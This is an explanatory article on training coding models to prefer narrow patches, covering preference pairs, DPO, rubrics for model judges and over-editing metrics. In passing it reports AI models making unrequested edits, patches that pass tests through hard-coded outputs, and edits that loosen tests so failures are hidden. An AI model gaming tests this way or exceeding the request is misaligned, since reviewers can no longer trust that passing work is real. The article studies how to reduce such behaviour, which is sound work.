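# Preference data and model-judge rubrics that favor targeted code patches

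## What a targeted patch is and why models are trained to prefer it

Developers often ask language models to change existing code. A developer describes a fault, and the model returns a patch (also called a diff), which is the set of lines to add, remove or replace. A targeted patch does everything the developer asked and changes only what the request requires. An unrequested change is an edit that the developer didn't ask for and the request doesn't require. Over-editing means fixing the problem correctly but changing more code than the fix needs. The companies and researchers who build coding models can discourage over-editing in post-training, the stage in which they adjust a model that already writes code toward the answers they want.

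Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, give a clear example of over-editing. They took a function from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks with reference solutions and tests, and introduced an off-by-one error, which puts a boundary one position away from where it should be. Changing one line fixes it. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, deleted five lines and inserted 60. The new lines validate the inputs, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. Both versions pass the task's five tests. They gave the same input to 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose five answers all passed, the median number of inserted lines per model ranged from 2 to 60, so the bug did not force the large rewrite.

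A unit test runs the finished program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. It doesn't use the earlier version of the program, so the result cannot depend on how much of the old code survived. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual evaluation as a function that returns 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A wholesale rewrite, a hard-coded output and a one-line repair can all score 1. Tests also cover only some inputs, and two programs that agree on those may differ on all the others.

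Zhu and colleagues argue that a reviewer must still work out what changed, whether the change is safe and how it relates to the original code, which takes longer for 65 changed lines than for one. Skimming the extra lines is risky because they can change how the program behaves. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied patches that 18 models wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. They reverted each block of changed lines on its own and reran the tests. On average, the tests still passed without 11% of a patch's code blocks. When they probed such blocks with further inputs, 89% changed the program's behavior, for instance by raising or swallowing an exception.

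Length alone doesn't determine whether a patch is targeted. A hard-coded output may be very short and still fail to do what the developer asked, while a long patch may be justified. In the study by Goel and colleagues, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, but only 1.09 times as many outside test files. Most of the extra lines were added tests, which a reviewer may welcome. A broad rewrite is also appropriate if the developer asks for a refactoring.

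### Where post-training can favor the larger patch

Much of post-training uses preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same request, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. In the off-by-one case, a useful pair would label the one-line fix as chosen and GPT-5.4's rewrite as rejected. A person, a test suite or another model can supply the label. The label records which answer won but not why. Larger patches can gain an unintended advantage here, because a labeler who sees two passing patches and has no rule about scope may well take the extra input checks as a sign of care.

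Labeling patches by tests alone could also favor larger ones. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 published repair systems on SWE-bench Verified. On average, the twelve systems that resolved the most issues changed 223% more lines than the developers' own patches, while the twelve that resolved the fewest changed 118% more. If a team collects patches from systems like these and marks the passing ones as chosen, larger patches could be chosen more often simply because stronger systems wrote them. This is an inference from a comparison across systems and may not hold among several answers from one model, but a team can easily check for it by comparing the sizes of its chosen and rejected patches.

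Many pipelines use the pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that reads a request and an answer and returns a number. The standard formulation turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a 2-point lead gives about 0.88. Training adjusts r until the predicted probabilities fit the labels. The coding model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the winning answers in the pairs tended to include input checks, the reward model may give higher scores for the checks themselves. Reinforcement learning will then train the coding model to add them even for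 requests that no labeler saw.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the coding model on the pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair it minimizes

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) ] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that a frozen starting copy gives to it, and β sets how closely training holds the model to that copy. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured from where the model started. No term in the formula represents correctness, scope or style. Whatever tends to separate chosen from rejected answers across the data is what the model learns, so if the chosen patches are mostly the longer ones, length is part of the lesson. DPO also leaves out the intermediate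 score that a team could have inspected for such a pattern before training on it.

A model judge is a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a person. It can label pairs, supply the reward during reinforcement learning, or filter data beforehand. Luo and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to filter 11,821 developer patches, keeping the 4,109 that it rated minimal. Using a judge makes large datasets affordable, but one model's biases then affect all the labels, whereas the biases of many human labelers might partly cancel out. The biases that matter most for patches are length bias, a tendency to score an answer higher because it is longer, and thoroughness bias, a tendency to reward visible extra work that the request does not need.

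A team can make a judge's verdicts more specific by giving it a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that the judge marks one by one. A simple scoring rule adds up the weights of the criteria met and divides by the total weight. The choice of criteria can favor larger patches even if the judge marks every one correctly. When every criterion requires something to be present (a fix, a guard against empty input, a clear error message), added code can earn points but never lose them.

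### Presence and absence criteria

A rubric can include presence criteria, which an answer meets by containing something, and absence criteria, which it meets by leaving something out. Both apply in a hypothetical example where a function should return the mean of every window of `size` neighboring values, and the developer writes, "The last window is missing from the output. Please fix."

```python
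def window_means(values, size):
    means = []
    for i in range(len(values) - size):
        means.append(sum(values[i:i + size]) / size)
    return means
```

A presence criterion for this request could read: "The loop reaches the final window." This patch meets it:

```diff
-    for i in range(len(values) - size):
+    for i in range(len(values) - size + 1):
```

An absence criterion could read: "The patch adds no input validation that the request does not call for." The next patch contains the same fix, so it meets the presence criterion as well, but it fails the absence criterion:

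```diff
+    if not isinstance(values, list):
+        raise TypeError("values must be a list")
     means = []
-    for i in range(len(values) - size):
+    for i in range(len(values) - size + 1):
```

The added check raises an error when a caller passes a tuple, which the original function accepted. Tests that use only lists would still pass. A rubric with only the presence criterion gives both patches full marks. Adding the absence criterion gives the narrow patch the higher score.

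Absence criteria cannot stand alone, because an empty patch meets all of them. A judge also has to check them differently. It can confirm that the loop reaches the final window by finding one line, but to confirm that a patch adds no needless validation, it must read the whole patch and decide whether the request required each addition.

### Why an instruction may not be enough

Instead of training a model to prefer targeted patches, a developer can tell it to leave the rest of the code alone. This needs no training data and works fairly well for single functions.

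Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of asking models to preserve existing code on 400 BigCodeBench problems. They planted one or two small bugs in each correct solution, so that they knew the minimal fix, and gave models every problem under two prompts. One prompt ended by asking the model to fix and complete the function. The other added "but keep as much of the original code as possible." They compared the prompts in 50 settings, each a model with or without extended reasoning. The added clause lowered excess edit distance in every setting, and the mean fell from 0.195 to 0.131. This metric is how much more a patch changes than the minimal fix does, as a share of the code's tokens. Correctness also improved on average. Pass@1, the share of problems that a model's single answer solves, rose by 2.3 points, with gains in 40 settings.

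About two thirds of the excess remained, however, and models differed widely in how much they responded. The excess for GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning fell from 0.299 to 0.157, still more than twice that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 without the clause (0.070). For one version of Qwen3 235B, Alibaba's open-weight model, it barely changed, from 0.304 to 0.296. Differences in default behavior between models were larger than the clause's effect on most of them, which is one reason to look at how they were trained.

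Stronger wording does better. Zhu and colleagues tested several instructions on the smaller Qwen3-14B, and a limit of three edited lines reduced excess edit distance to 0.024, compared with 0.074 for the original clause and 0.123 for no clause. Pass@1 stayed within a point of its value with no clause. But no minimal fix in that benchmark touches more than two lines, so a three-line limit fits every problem in it, while a developer with a real bug seldom knows the right limit beforehand.

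A second controlled comparison supports the same conclusion. Chai and colleagues planted bugs in working programs and measured precision, roughly the share of a model's edited lines that the repair needed. On a sample of 500 programs, they either asked models for minimal debugging or let them edit freely. Without the request, precision fell for every model they tested, by 40 points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They call prompt-level constraints "necessary but insufficient", because on their main benchmark, where every model received the minimal-edit request, GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76% of programs with a precision of only 40%. Typical precision on ordinary bugs of this kind is probably somewhat higher, because the benchmark leaves out 1,838 easier programs that at least seven of the nine models had repaired perfectly. On a separate set with multi-line and repository-level bugs,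 the newer GPT-5.5 reached 61% precision while passing 84% of the time.

Goel and colleagues cite Luo and colleagues for the claim that minimality prompts "barely help" on whole repositories, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Luo and colleagues compared 28 published systems by whether the system's prompt told the model to keep changes small. Systems with an explicit instruction wrote patches with 209% more changed lines than the developers' patches, and systems with no instruction wrote 191% more. But nobody ran the same system with and without the instruction. The 28 systems differ in their underlying models, in how much code they show the model and in whether they revise a patch repeatedly, and any of these differences could hide an effect of the prompt. Systems with only implicit guidance toward small changes had by far the smallest patches, at 49.65% above the developers'.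 It would be odd for implicit guidance to work that much better than an explicit instruction, so those systems more likely differed in other ways. Luo and colleagues themselves describe their analysis as showing association, not causation.

In a more direct test of prompting from the same paper, Luo and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make finished patches from four repair systems more concise. For SWE-agent, whose patches were the most bloated of the four, the surplus over the developers' patches fell from 691% to 42%. But on this repository-level benchmark of 500 issues, each system lost between 29 and 44 that it had previously resolved, because the prompted model cut code the fixes depended on. Shortening a finished patch differs from being told to be careful while writing the fix, so the loss may not carry over to that case. The result does show that pressure to make patches smaller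 can break working ones when the model can't reliably tell which edits matter.

RECAP, the system that Luo and colleagues built in response, uses training instead of a prompt. It is a small model that takes a finished patch and returns a tighter one. They first trained it to imitate concise patches, then applied DPO to pairs in which the developer's concise patch was chosen and a larger attempt by the model itself was rejected. Averaged over the four systems, the surplus in changed lines fell from 242% to 4%. Three systems resolved more issues than before (4, 4 and 24 more) and one resolved 4 fewer. With imitation alone, the average was 276 issues resolved, compared with 332 after DPO, so the preference pairs did more than make patches shorter. In another mode, RECAP runs the tests and restores the original patch whenever the tighter one fails. The gain in this mode is as high as 42 issues,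 but that figure overstates the improvement because the tests used to decide which patch to keep are also used to score the result.

RECAP works only on finished patches, so the model that wrote them still over-edits. A team that wants a narrow first draft has to train that model directly to prefer targeted patches.

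## Deciding which of two working patches is better

To train a model to prefer targeted patches, a team has to label pairs in which both patches pass the tests. Labelers need a written standard before they start, or each will settle close cases by personal taste. The standard should first require that a patch do everything the developer asked and break nothing else. If both patches meet that requirement, the better one has fewer edits that the request doesn't need. If neither has unneeded edits, the pair is a tie, even when one patch is much shorter, and the team should leave it out of the preference data.

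Patch size is not a separate criterion in this standard. Removing unneeded edits makes a patch smaller, so the chosen patches will usually be the smaller ones. But a labeler who judges by line count will sometimes choose a patch that is short only because it leaves part of the work undone.

Passing the tests is good but incomplete evidence that a patch is correct. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* reports a false-positive rate of 1.85% for its tests, where a false positive is a patch that passes but is functionally wrong. Maintainers of real projects object to passing patches much more often. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three open-source Python projects review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written each one. After adjusting for noise in their decisions, METR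 found that the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

METR's study doesn't show how often needless changes led to a rejection. Maintainers chose among three reasons: the patch failed at its core function, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor. Changes to unrelated code counted under the second reason only if they broke something, and the third combined verbosity with departures from project standards. METR also removed leftover debugging files before the review, so maintainers never saw one common kind of unrequested change.

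The same maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, so a single accept-or-reject verdict is a noisy label. Asking several people to compare two patches for the same request, as two studies described below did, may give steadier results.

### Measuring edits against a known fix

Excess edit distance, which Zhu and colleagues used to compare prompts, works only when a team knows the minimal fix. Let C be the buggy code, G the known minimal fix (the gold fix) and M the model's output. The distance d between two versions is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other, divided by the token count of the longer version. The excess is

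E(M) = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Suppose the buggy function has 80 tokens and the gold fix replaces one of them, so d(G, C) = 1/80 = 0.0125. The model returns a 120-token function that differs from the buggy one by 40 insertions and 5 replacements, so d(M, C) = 45/120 = 0.375. The excess is 0.375 − 0.0125 = 0.3625, and it would be 0 if the model had changed exactly as much as the gold fix.

An output that changes nothing has an excess slightly below 0, so Zhu and colleagues compute the excess only for repairs that pass the tests. They strip comments first, so a model can rewrite every comment without increasing the excess. Because the formula divides by length, the 45 edits from the example would give an excess of only about 0.05 in an 800-token function. The measure works for comparing two patches to the same function, but a single cutoff across functions of very different lengths would be too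 strict for short ones and too lenient for long ones.

Edit distance also doesn't show whether the new code is harder to follow, so Zhu and colleagues use added cognitive complexity. Cognitive complexity is a score that rises with each branch or loop, and rises more when they are nested. Added complexity is the score of the model's output minus that of the gold fix. In the `window_means` example from the previous section, the needless type check adds one branch, so its added complexity is 1. A line that converted `values` to another type would lengthen the patch without adding complexity, so this measure misses a good deal of over-editing.

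*Precise Debugging Benchmark* takes a different approach and counts lines. For each planted bug, the scoring program applies the known fixes for all the other bugs, puts in the model's own edits for this one, and runs the tests. If they pass, the program searches those edits for the smallest subset that still passes. The lines in that subset earn credit, up to the length of the known fix plus a small tolerance. Two ratios follow:

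precision = credited lines / all lines the model edited

recall = bugs repaired / bugs planted

For example, a model might edit ten lines in a program with two one-line bugs, where one of the edited lines repairs the first bug and two others repair the second. With the benchmark's tolerance of two extra lines per bug, precision is 3/10 and recall is 2/2. Without the tolerance, precision would fall to 2/10, because the model would get no credit for the extra line in a reasonable two-line repair.

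Models can rank very differently on precision and pass rate. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking had the highest pass rate of the nine models on the main benchmark, 79.0%, but the second-lowest precision, 45.0%. Qwen3-Coder-480B passed less often (70.3%) but had a precision of 65.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest precision, 71.8%. Letting models run the tests and try again raised pass rates but not precision. Even with test feedback, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached a precision of only about 50%.

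### How well the measures match human judgment

These measures are useful for labeling only if they match people's judgments. Zhu and colleagues showed the same 100 pairs of passing repairs to three annotators, each with five to ten years of development experience. The researchers hid the model names and metric values and balanced the order of the patches. The annotators chose which patch in each pair was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original code.

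The majority of annotators chose the patch with the lower excess edit distance in 94.8% of decided cases for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness. They chose the patch with less added cognitive complexity in only 72.7% and 69.2%, respectively, even after Zhu and colleagues left out pairs where both patches had the same complexity. The annotators were unanimous on 77 of the 100 pairs for ease of review and 89 for faithfulness.

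The high agreement probably applies more to clear cases than to close ones, since the percentages exclude pairs that the majority called a tie or on which no majority formed. The annotators also knew the researchers personally. The question about ease of review is more informative than the other one, because "faithful to the original" nearly describes what edit distance measures.

A separate audit shows why a team shouldn't turn the distance directly into a label. One annotator examined 100 passing repairs with high excess distance and found that 79 contained needless edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes, and 4 were unclear. Excluding the unclear cases, 82.3% of the 96 repairs contained needless edits (95% confidence interval 73.5% to 88.6%). On a sample like this, a team that marked every high-distance patch as over-edited would be wrong about one time in six and would teach the model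 to avoid some valid repairs.

*PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures on 50 real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of faults in Java projects. For each bug, three annotators with doctorates in computer science chose between two plausible patches. In the first round, the researchers drew the pairs at random. In the second, they kept only pairs where the measure under test favored one patch and at least one indicator of patch size favored the other.

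The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three annotators. F1 here summarizes how well a measure predicts an annotator's choices. A perfect measure scores 1, and guessing between two patches scores about 0.5.

| Measure | Random pairs | Conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Character edit distance | 0.84–0.95 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Share of lines kept from the buggy code | 0.85–0.96 | 0.74–0.83 |
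| Number of changed lines | 0.69–0.79 | 0.45–0.53 |
| Number of changed tokens | 0.64–0.72 | 0.48–0.52 |

Line counts do badly partly because a diff records a modified line as one deletion and one insertion, no matter how much of the line changed. In the Defects4J bug Cli-28, the fix replaces `break` with `continue`, which counts as two changed lines. A complete rewrite of the same line would also count as two, but character distance distinguishes the two edits.

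The near-chance scores in the last column overstate the weakness of line counts on ordinary pairs, because Yang and colleagues chose the pairs in that round for disagreement. They built a different set of conflicting pairs for each measure, so the rows don't compare the measures on the same pairs. They had also told the annotators to avoid unnecessary modifications. The study is good evidence that edit distance matches the judgments of people who apply this standard, but weaker evidence that developers would choose the standard on their own.

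### Finding unneeded edits without a known fix

For most real bugs nobody knows the smallest fix. The developer's own patch is one solution among several, and it may contain extra edits too. The block-by-block reversal that Goel and colleagues used needs no known fix. It is part of their method, Delta Residue Attribution, which also traces each block to the moment when the agent wrote it. The method has four steps:

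1. A program replays the agent's recorded file edits on the original code and notes which step wrote each line. Goel and colleagues discard the run if the result differs from the submitted patch.
2. The program splits the patch into blocks of neighboring changed lines, joining blocks with no more than one unchanged line between them. It sorts the blocks into code, tests, documentation, configuration, and comments or formatting.
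3. Fixed rules and a language model label the step that wrote each block as debugging, fixing or cleaning up.
4. The program restores the original lines of one block, leaves the rest of the patch in place, and reruns the task's tests. If a test fails, the block counts as needed.

The share of needed blocks is the patch's necessity precision:

necessity precision = blocks whose removal makes the tests fail / all blocks

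Goel and colleagues illustrate necessity precision with a function, `parse_date`, that raises an error on an empty string when it should return `None`. An agent's patch has four blocks: the fix, a type check, a debug log and a renamed variable. Only removing the fix makes the test fail, so the patch's necessity precision is 1/4.

In the 6,728 agent patches for SWE-bench Verified, 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks came from steps in which the agent was writing its fix, and only 154 blocks came from debugging steps. Labelers who look mainly for stray print statements will miss most of the over-editing, because the agent presented nearly all of the unneeded code as part of its solution.

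Removing one block at a time does not always show which code a patch needs. If a patch contains two checks that each prevent the same crash, the tests pass without either one, so both count as unneeded even though the patch needs one of them. A needless helper function counts as needed if the patch also includes a line that calls it, because removing the helper alone causes a failure. A patch with only one code block always scores 1 on code, and half of the developers' patches have only one.

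The padded patch for `window_means` falls into the same gap. Only one unchanged line separates its type check from the corrected loop, so Delta Residue Attribution joins them into one block. Reverting that block also removes the fix, and the test fails. The other measures do register the check:

| Measure | One-line fix | Same fix plus type check |
|---|---|---|
| Excess edit distance | 0 | 0.25 |
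| Added cognitive complexity | 0 | 1 |
| Edit precision | 1 | 0.33 |
| Necessity precision | 1 | 1 |

The distance in the second column comes from 16 inserted tokens in a 53-token function body, compared with 2 in a 39-token body for the gold fix. A team that plants its own bugs can use all four measures. On real bugs, it may have only the last measure and should also have a person read each block.

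Line counts and necessity precision rank agents and developers differently. Agents changed 2.33 times as many lines as developers on SWE-bench Verified, but only 21% of their extra edits were to code, while 61% were to tests and 13% to documentation. On code alone, average necessity precision was 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers did, and only three, all versions of Google's Gemini Flash, left significantly more.

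### Why a stronger check reverses the comparison

This result depends on what the tests cover. If a developer fixes a related case that no test exercises, Delta Residue Attribution will count that code as unneeded. Goel and colleagues therefore built a stronger version of the oracle, the check that decides whether a block is needed.

For each code block that could be removed without making the tests fail, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote short scripts that call the affected code and print the results. Goel and colleagues ran the scripts on three versions of the program: the full patch, the patch without the block, and the developer's patch. They reclassified the block as needed if the developer's version behaved like the full patch, and left it classified as unneeded if the developer's version behaved like the patch without the block.

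The developers' average rose from 0.864 to 0.970 and the agents' from 0.887 to 0.925, so the agents went from leading by 2.3 points to trailing by 4.5.

The stronger check favors developers because it uses their own patch as the reference. A developer's block counts as needed whenever removing it changes the scripts' output, which happened for 363 of the 432 developer blocks that Goel and colleagues probed (84%). Removing an agent's block changed the output more often, in 89% of cases, but the block also had to match what the developer had done, and only 1,263 of 3,559 (35.5%) passed that check.

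Goel and colleagues also tried a third rule, which counts a block as needed if it changes behavior at all. Under this rule, agents scored 0.978 and developers 0.970. So the reversal comes from agents adding behavior that the developer's patch lacks, not from agents writing more dead code.

Whether that behavior is excess depends on the request. Suppose a developer reports a crash on empty input, and an agent fixes it but also changes how the function handles negative numbers. The tests may pass with the extra change, and the developer's own patch may not include it, but neither fact settles whether the developer asked for it. Labelers have to read the request and use the test results and the developer's patch as evidence of what the request required.

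The developer's patch is a weak reference on some benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repository tasks, the developers' own necessity precision was only about 0.5. Goel and colleagues have not yet collected human labels on whether reviewers would remove the blocks their method marks as unneeded. As a substitute, they checked whether those blocks lay outside every function the developer had touched, and 43% did. The method's verdict predicted whether a block lay outside those functions much better than block size did, but a block's location is only an indirect sign of what a reviewer would want.

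### Rules for tests, documentation, checks and wide changes

The evidence supports some specific rules, which a team can give to labelers and later turn into rubric items.

Labelers should first compare the non-test code in the two patches, leaving added tests out of that comparison. Otherwise a model that writes careful regression tests will seem to over-edit. The added tests are often useful. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in patched code, and the agents' new tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files. The new tests also caught 22.7% of the planted bugs that the benchmark's own tests missed.

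Added tests should count against a patch if the developer asked for none, or if they exist only to cover unneeded code. The second case is fairly common. In patches that edited tests and also contained unneeded code, 37.8% of the test blocks referred to names found only in that code. Labelers should treat an edit that loosens an existing test more seriously, as a question of correctness, because it can hide a failure.

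Tests can't show whether a documentation edit is needed, and excess edit distance doesn't count comments, so labelers have to judge these edits by reading them. An edit is needed if the fix would otherwise make existing text false, as when a docstring describes the old return value. A changelog entry is also needed if the project requires one with every fix. Rewording a correct comment is an unrequested change.

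Defensive checks deserve the most attention because they are so common. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 530 passing repairs with an excess distance of at least 0.5, and it found broad validation, checks or fallbacks in 64.2%. Labelers should ask whether the request, the function's documented behavior or the fix itself calls for the check. In the `parse_date` example, this check is the fix:

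```python
if text == "":
    return None
```

The next one looks similar, but nobody asked for it:

```python
if not isinstance(text, str):
    return None
```

The extra check may also do harm, since a caller who passes a number by mistake would now get `None` instead of an error. A check is needed when the fix introduces a new danger, such as dividing by a count that can be zero, but "it can't hurt" isn't a sufficient reason to add one. For Cli-28, one of the models that Yang and colleagues trained made the correct repair but also added a guard against null or empty strings. The patch passed the tests, but a reviewer would have to work out why a fix for a loop that stopped too early included another branch.

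The same classification also found that in 63.2% of the repairs, the model solved the task again in its own way instead of repairing the existing method. In 34.7%, it changed the function's outputs or side effects. If existing callers rely on the old behavior, such a change is an error, and the patch should lose on correctness even if no test catches it.

Some requests need wide changes, and the standard must not count those changes against a patch. Suppose a developer asks for a new required argument on a function that twelve files call. A targeted patch updates all twelve files. A patch that edits only the function is much smaller but breaks the program. If no test covers one of the calls, the tests will still pass when Delta Residue Attribution reverts the edit to that call, and the method will wrongly mark the edit as unneeded. Labelers should therefore trace each edit back to the request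 before accepting such a result.

New features and refactorings need the same care. Zhu and colleagues exclude both from their benchmark because broad rewrites can be intentional in such tasks. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long tasks that are mostly new features, code made up 58% of the agents' extra edits, and necessity precision was about the same for agents (0.797) and developers (0.785). Labelers can't expect requests like these to have a single smallest patch, and should reject only the edits they can't connect to anything the developer asked for.

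Often both patches in a pair contain unneeded edits. Labelers should then give more weight to edits that change what the program does than to edits that only change how the code looks. One needless check that rejects input the function used to accept is worse than three renamed local variables, even if the renames touch more lines. If the labelers still can't agree, the team should drop the pair, because an arbitrary label would add noise to training.

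## Building pairs in which the narrow fix wins

A written standard lets labelers judge two patches, but a team still needs patches worth comparing. Two answers sampled at random often make a poor pair. One may fail the tests, or the two may differ in so many ways that nobody can tell what the label rewards. Teams can build better pairs in six steps:

1. Collect tasks with a known small fix. The easiest way is to plant a bug in a program that passes its tests, because undoing the bug is then the fix.
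2. Sample several patches for each task.
3. Discard the patches that fail the tests.
4. Rank the remaining patches by how much they change.
5. Pair a patch from the top of the ranking (chosen) with one from the bottom (rejected).
6. Read a sample of the pairs and remove the kinds that turn out to have wrong labels.

### Planting bugs and ranking the repairs

Zhu and colleagues used the first five steps to make DPO pairs for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Their training set has 4,141 programs from DeepCoder, a public set of coding problems, with one to ten planted faults each. They kept a program only if the faults made it fail its tests. The faults come from 14 families of rule-based changes, such as swapping `<` with `<=`, shifting a slice by one position, reversing a sort or deleting a call to `.copy()`.

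For each faulty program, they generated eight candidate repairs, kept those that passed, and ranked them by edit distance to the reference repair, which undoes the planted faults. The closest repair became the chosen answer and the farthest the rejected one.

Suppose a model returns the eight candidates below for the `window_means` function, whose loop stops one window early. The reference repair has 39 tokens. Each distance is the number of token edits between the candidate and the reference, divided by the token count of the longer of the two.

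| Candidate | Tests | Distance to reference | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `len(values) - size + 1` | pass | 0 | chosen |
| 2. `len(values) + 1 - size` | pass | 4/39 = 0.10 | none |
| 3. Candidate 1, with `means` renamed to `result` | pass | 3/39 = 0.08 | none |
| 4. Candidate 1 plus a type check on `values` | pass | 14/53 = 0.26 | none |
| 5. Candidate 4 plus an error if `size <= 0` | pass | 24/63 = 0.38 | none |
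| 6. Candidate 5 plus an early return for an empty list | pass | 31/70 = 0.44 | rejected |
| 7. `len(values)`, which adds incomplete windows | fail | – | discarded |
| 8. A type check with the loop unchanged | fail | – | discarded |

The recipe pairs candidate 1 with candidate 6. This is a good pair because both patches contain the same fix, and the rejected one adds three checks the developer didn't request.

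If the model had not produced candidate 1, the recipe would have chosen candidate 3, which includes a needless renaming, over candidate 2. Candidate 2 is a valid fix that changes only two tokens of the buggy code, as many as the reference does. It ranks lower only because it expresses the fix differently from the reference. Excess edit distance avoids this mistake because it measures from the buggy code, which gives candidate 2 an excess of 0 and candidate 3 an excess of 0.08.

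Measuring from the buggy code causes a different problem when a program has several faults. One fault may break the tests while another lies in a branch that no test reaches. A patch that repairs only the first fault would pass the tests, change less than the reference and become the chosen answer. Such patches may not be rare. Across the training methods that Zhu and colleagues compared, 8.5% of the correct repairs on unfamiliar kinds of fault changed fewer tokens than the reference, although some of those may just be shorter fixes. A team can prevent this by first planting each fault alone and keeping only those that make a test fail.

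The recipe also yields few pairs from hard tasks, since a pair needs at least two passing candidates. If each of eight candidates passes independently with probability p, the chance of getting two or more is

P = 1 − (1 − p)⁸ − 8p(1 − p)⁷

This gives 96% for p = 0.5, 50% for p = 0.2 and 19% for p = 0.1. The dataset therefore over-represents bugs that the model already repairs well, unless the team samples more candidates for the hard ones.

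Even with two passing candidates, the gap between them may be too small to mean anything. If only candidates 1 and 2 had passed, the recipe would have labeled a perfectly good fix as rejected. To see how distance relates to over-editing, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort 8,195 passing repairs into categories of over-editing, or into none:

| Excess edit distance | Repairs | Share with no over-editing category |
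|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 2,644 | 98.3% |
| Up to 0.1 | 1,432 | 64.8% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 2,083 | 29.6% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 1,506 | 14.5% |
| 0.5 or more | 530 | 2.1% |

A rejected patch with an excess below 0.1 thus probably has no recognizable over-editing. Requiring an excess of at least 0.3 on the rejected side would remove most such pairs, but also some whose rejected patch has a real but short unneeded edit. Pairs with a large gap still need reading, because the human audit of high-distance repairs found a far higher share of valid alternative fixes than the 2.1% in the last row. GPT-5.5 may have counted some of these fixes as over-editing.

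### Other sources of bugs and labels

Rule-based faults are easy to control but limited in kind. Most change an operator, a constant or a call, and none is a bug that spans several files or comes from misreading the request. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, get more variety by prompting a model to plant bugs in a correct program. They sample a set of buggy versions and keep a smaller subset, chosen so that its two most similar members are as different as possible. They call this min-max sampling. The similarity of two versions is

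similarity(A, B) = 1 − (line edits between A and B) / (lines in A)

Suppose a ten-line program has four buggy versions. Versions A and B each change line 4 in a different way, so their similarity is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Version C changes line 7, and version D changes lines 7, 8 and 9. The similarity of A and C is 0.8, and that of A and D is 0.6. If a team keeps two versions, min-max sampling avoids keeping near-duplicates A and B together. But it pairs A with D rather than C, although D needs a three-line fix and C needs only one. Used alone, the method favors widespread bugs, while narrow pairs need localized ones. Before sampling, a team should limit the number of changed lines and confirm that every version fails the tests.

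In PRepair, Ke and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. The model writes a group of repairs for each bug, and large edits lower the reward only when enough repairs in the group are correct. This is meant to keep the model from learning to make small edits before it can fix the bug. A team building pairs can similarly skip tasks on which almost every candidate fails, since the few that pass may have done so by luck.

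AdaPatcher, a repair system that Dai and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses preference learning to favor small modifications. According to Zhu and colleagues, it combines this with a bug locator that reads runtime traces (records of what a program did while it ran). The preference stage uses DPO-positive, a variant of DPO that adds a penalty if the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was before training. The traces help a model find the bug, but a team can collect them only for programs it can run on a failing input. Favoring small modifications also carries the usual risk that a patch wins because it is incomplete. Zhu and colleagues had no traces, so they tested only the preference stage, using their own pairs. Their comparison therefore helps evaluate DPO-positive but not the quality of AdaPatcher's pairs.

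Real commits supply bugs that developers actually had. Luo and colleagues used the fixes in such commits as the chosen answers for RECAP. The main weakness is that a developer's patch isn't always narrow, especially on SWE-bench Pro. On 345 of its tasks, Goel and colleagues found that the developers' patches averaged 12.4 code blocks, while those of GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, averaged 9.0. A larger share of the model's blocks (61%) than of the developers' was also needed to pass the tests. A team that always chose the developer's patch on such tasks would often reward the wider one. It is safer to rank that patch with the other candidates.

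Using commits as the chosen patches also creates a difference in authorship. If a person wrote every chosen patch and a model wrote every rejected one, the model in training can fit the labels by imitating human naming and comment style, regardless of the scope of the edits. A team can reduce this effect by using model-written patches for both sides of a pair whenever the model produces a narrow enough fix.

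Human labelers can read the request and notice a missing or unneeded edit that no test covers, but their time is expensive and they disagree on close pairs. Model judges cost much less but may favor longer answers. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams (2026) found that records of which suggestions developers accepted, which look like a cheap substitute for labelers and model judges, were useful but not sufficient. Fixed rules for selecting training examples from editor recordings let in weak edits and excluded some good ones, and the resulting data didn't improve training. The teams then had a model judge check each example for coherence and quality.

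### Padded pairs from pruned patches

Candidates 1 and 6 happen to form a padded pair, in which both patches contain the same fix but only one also has unneeded edits. In most sampled pairs, the fixes themselves differ too. One patch may edit the loop while the other replaces it with a library call, so the label reflects the choice of method as well as the extra code.

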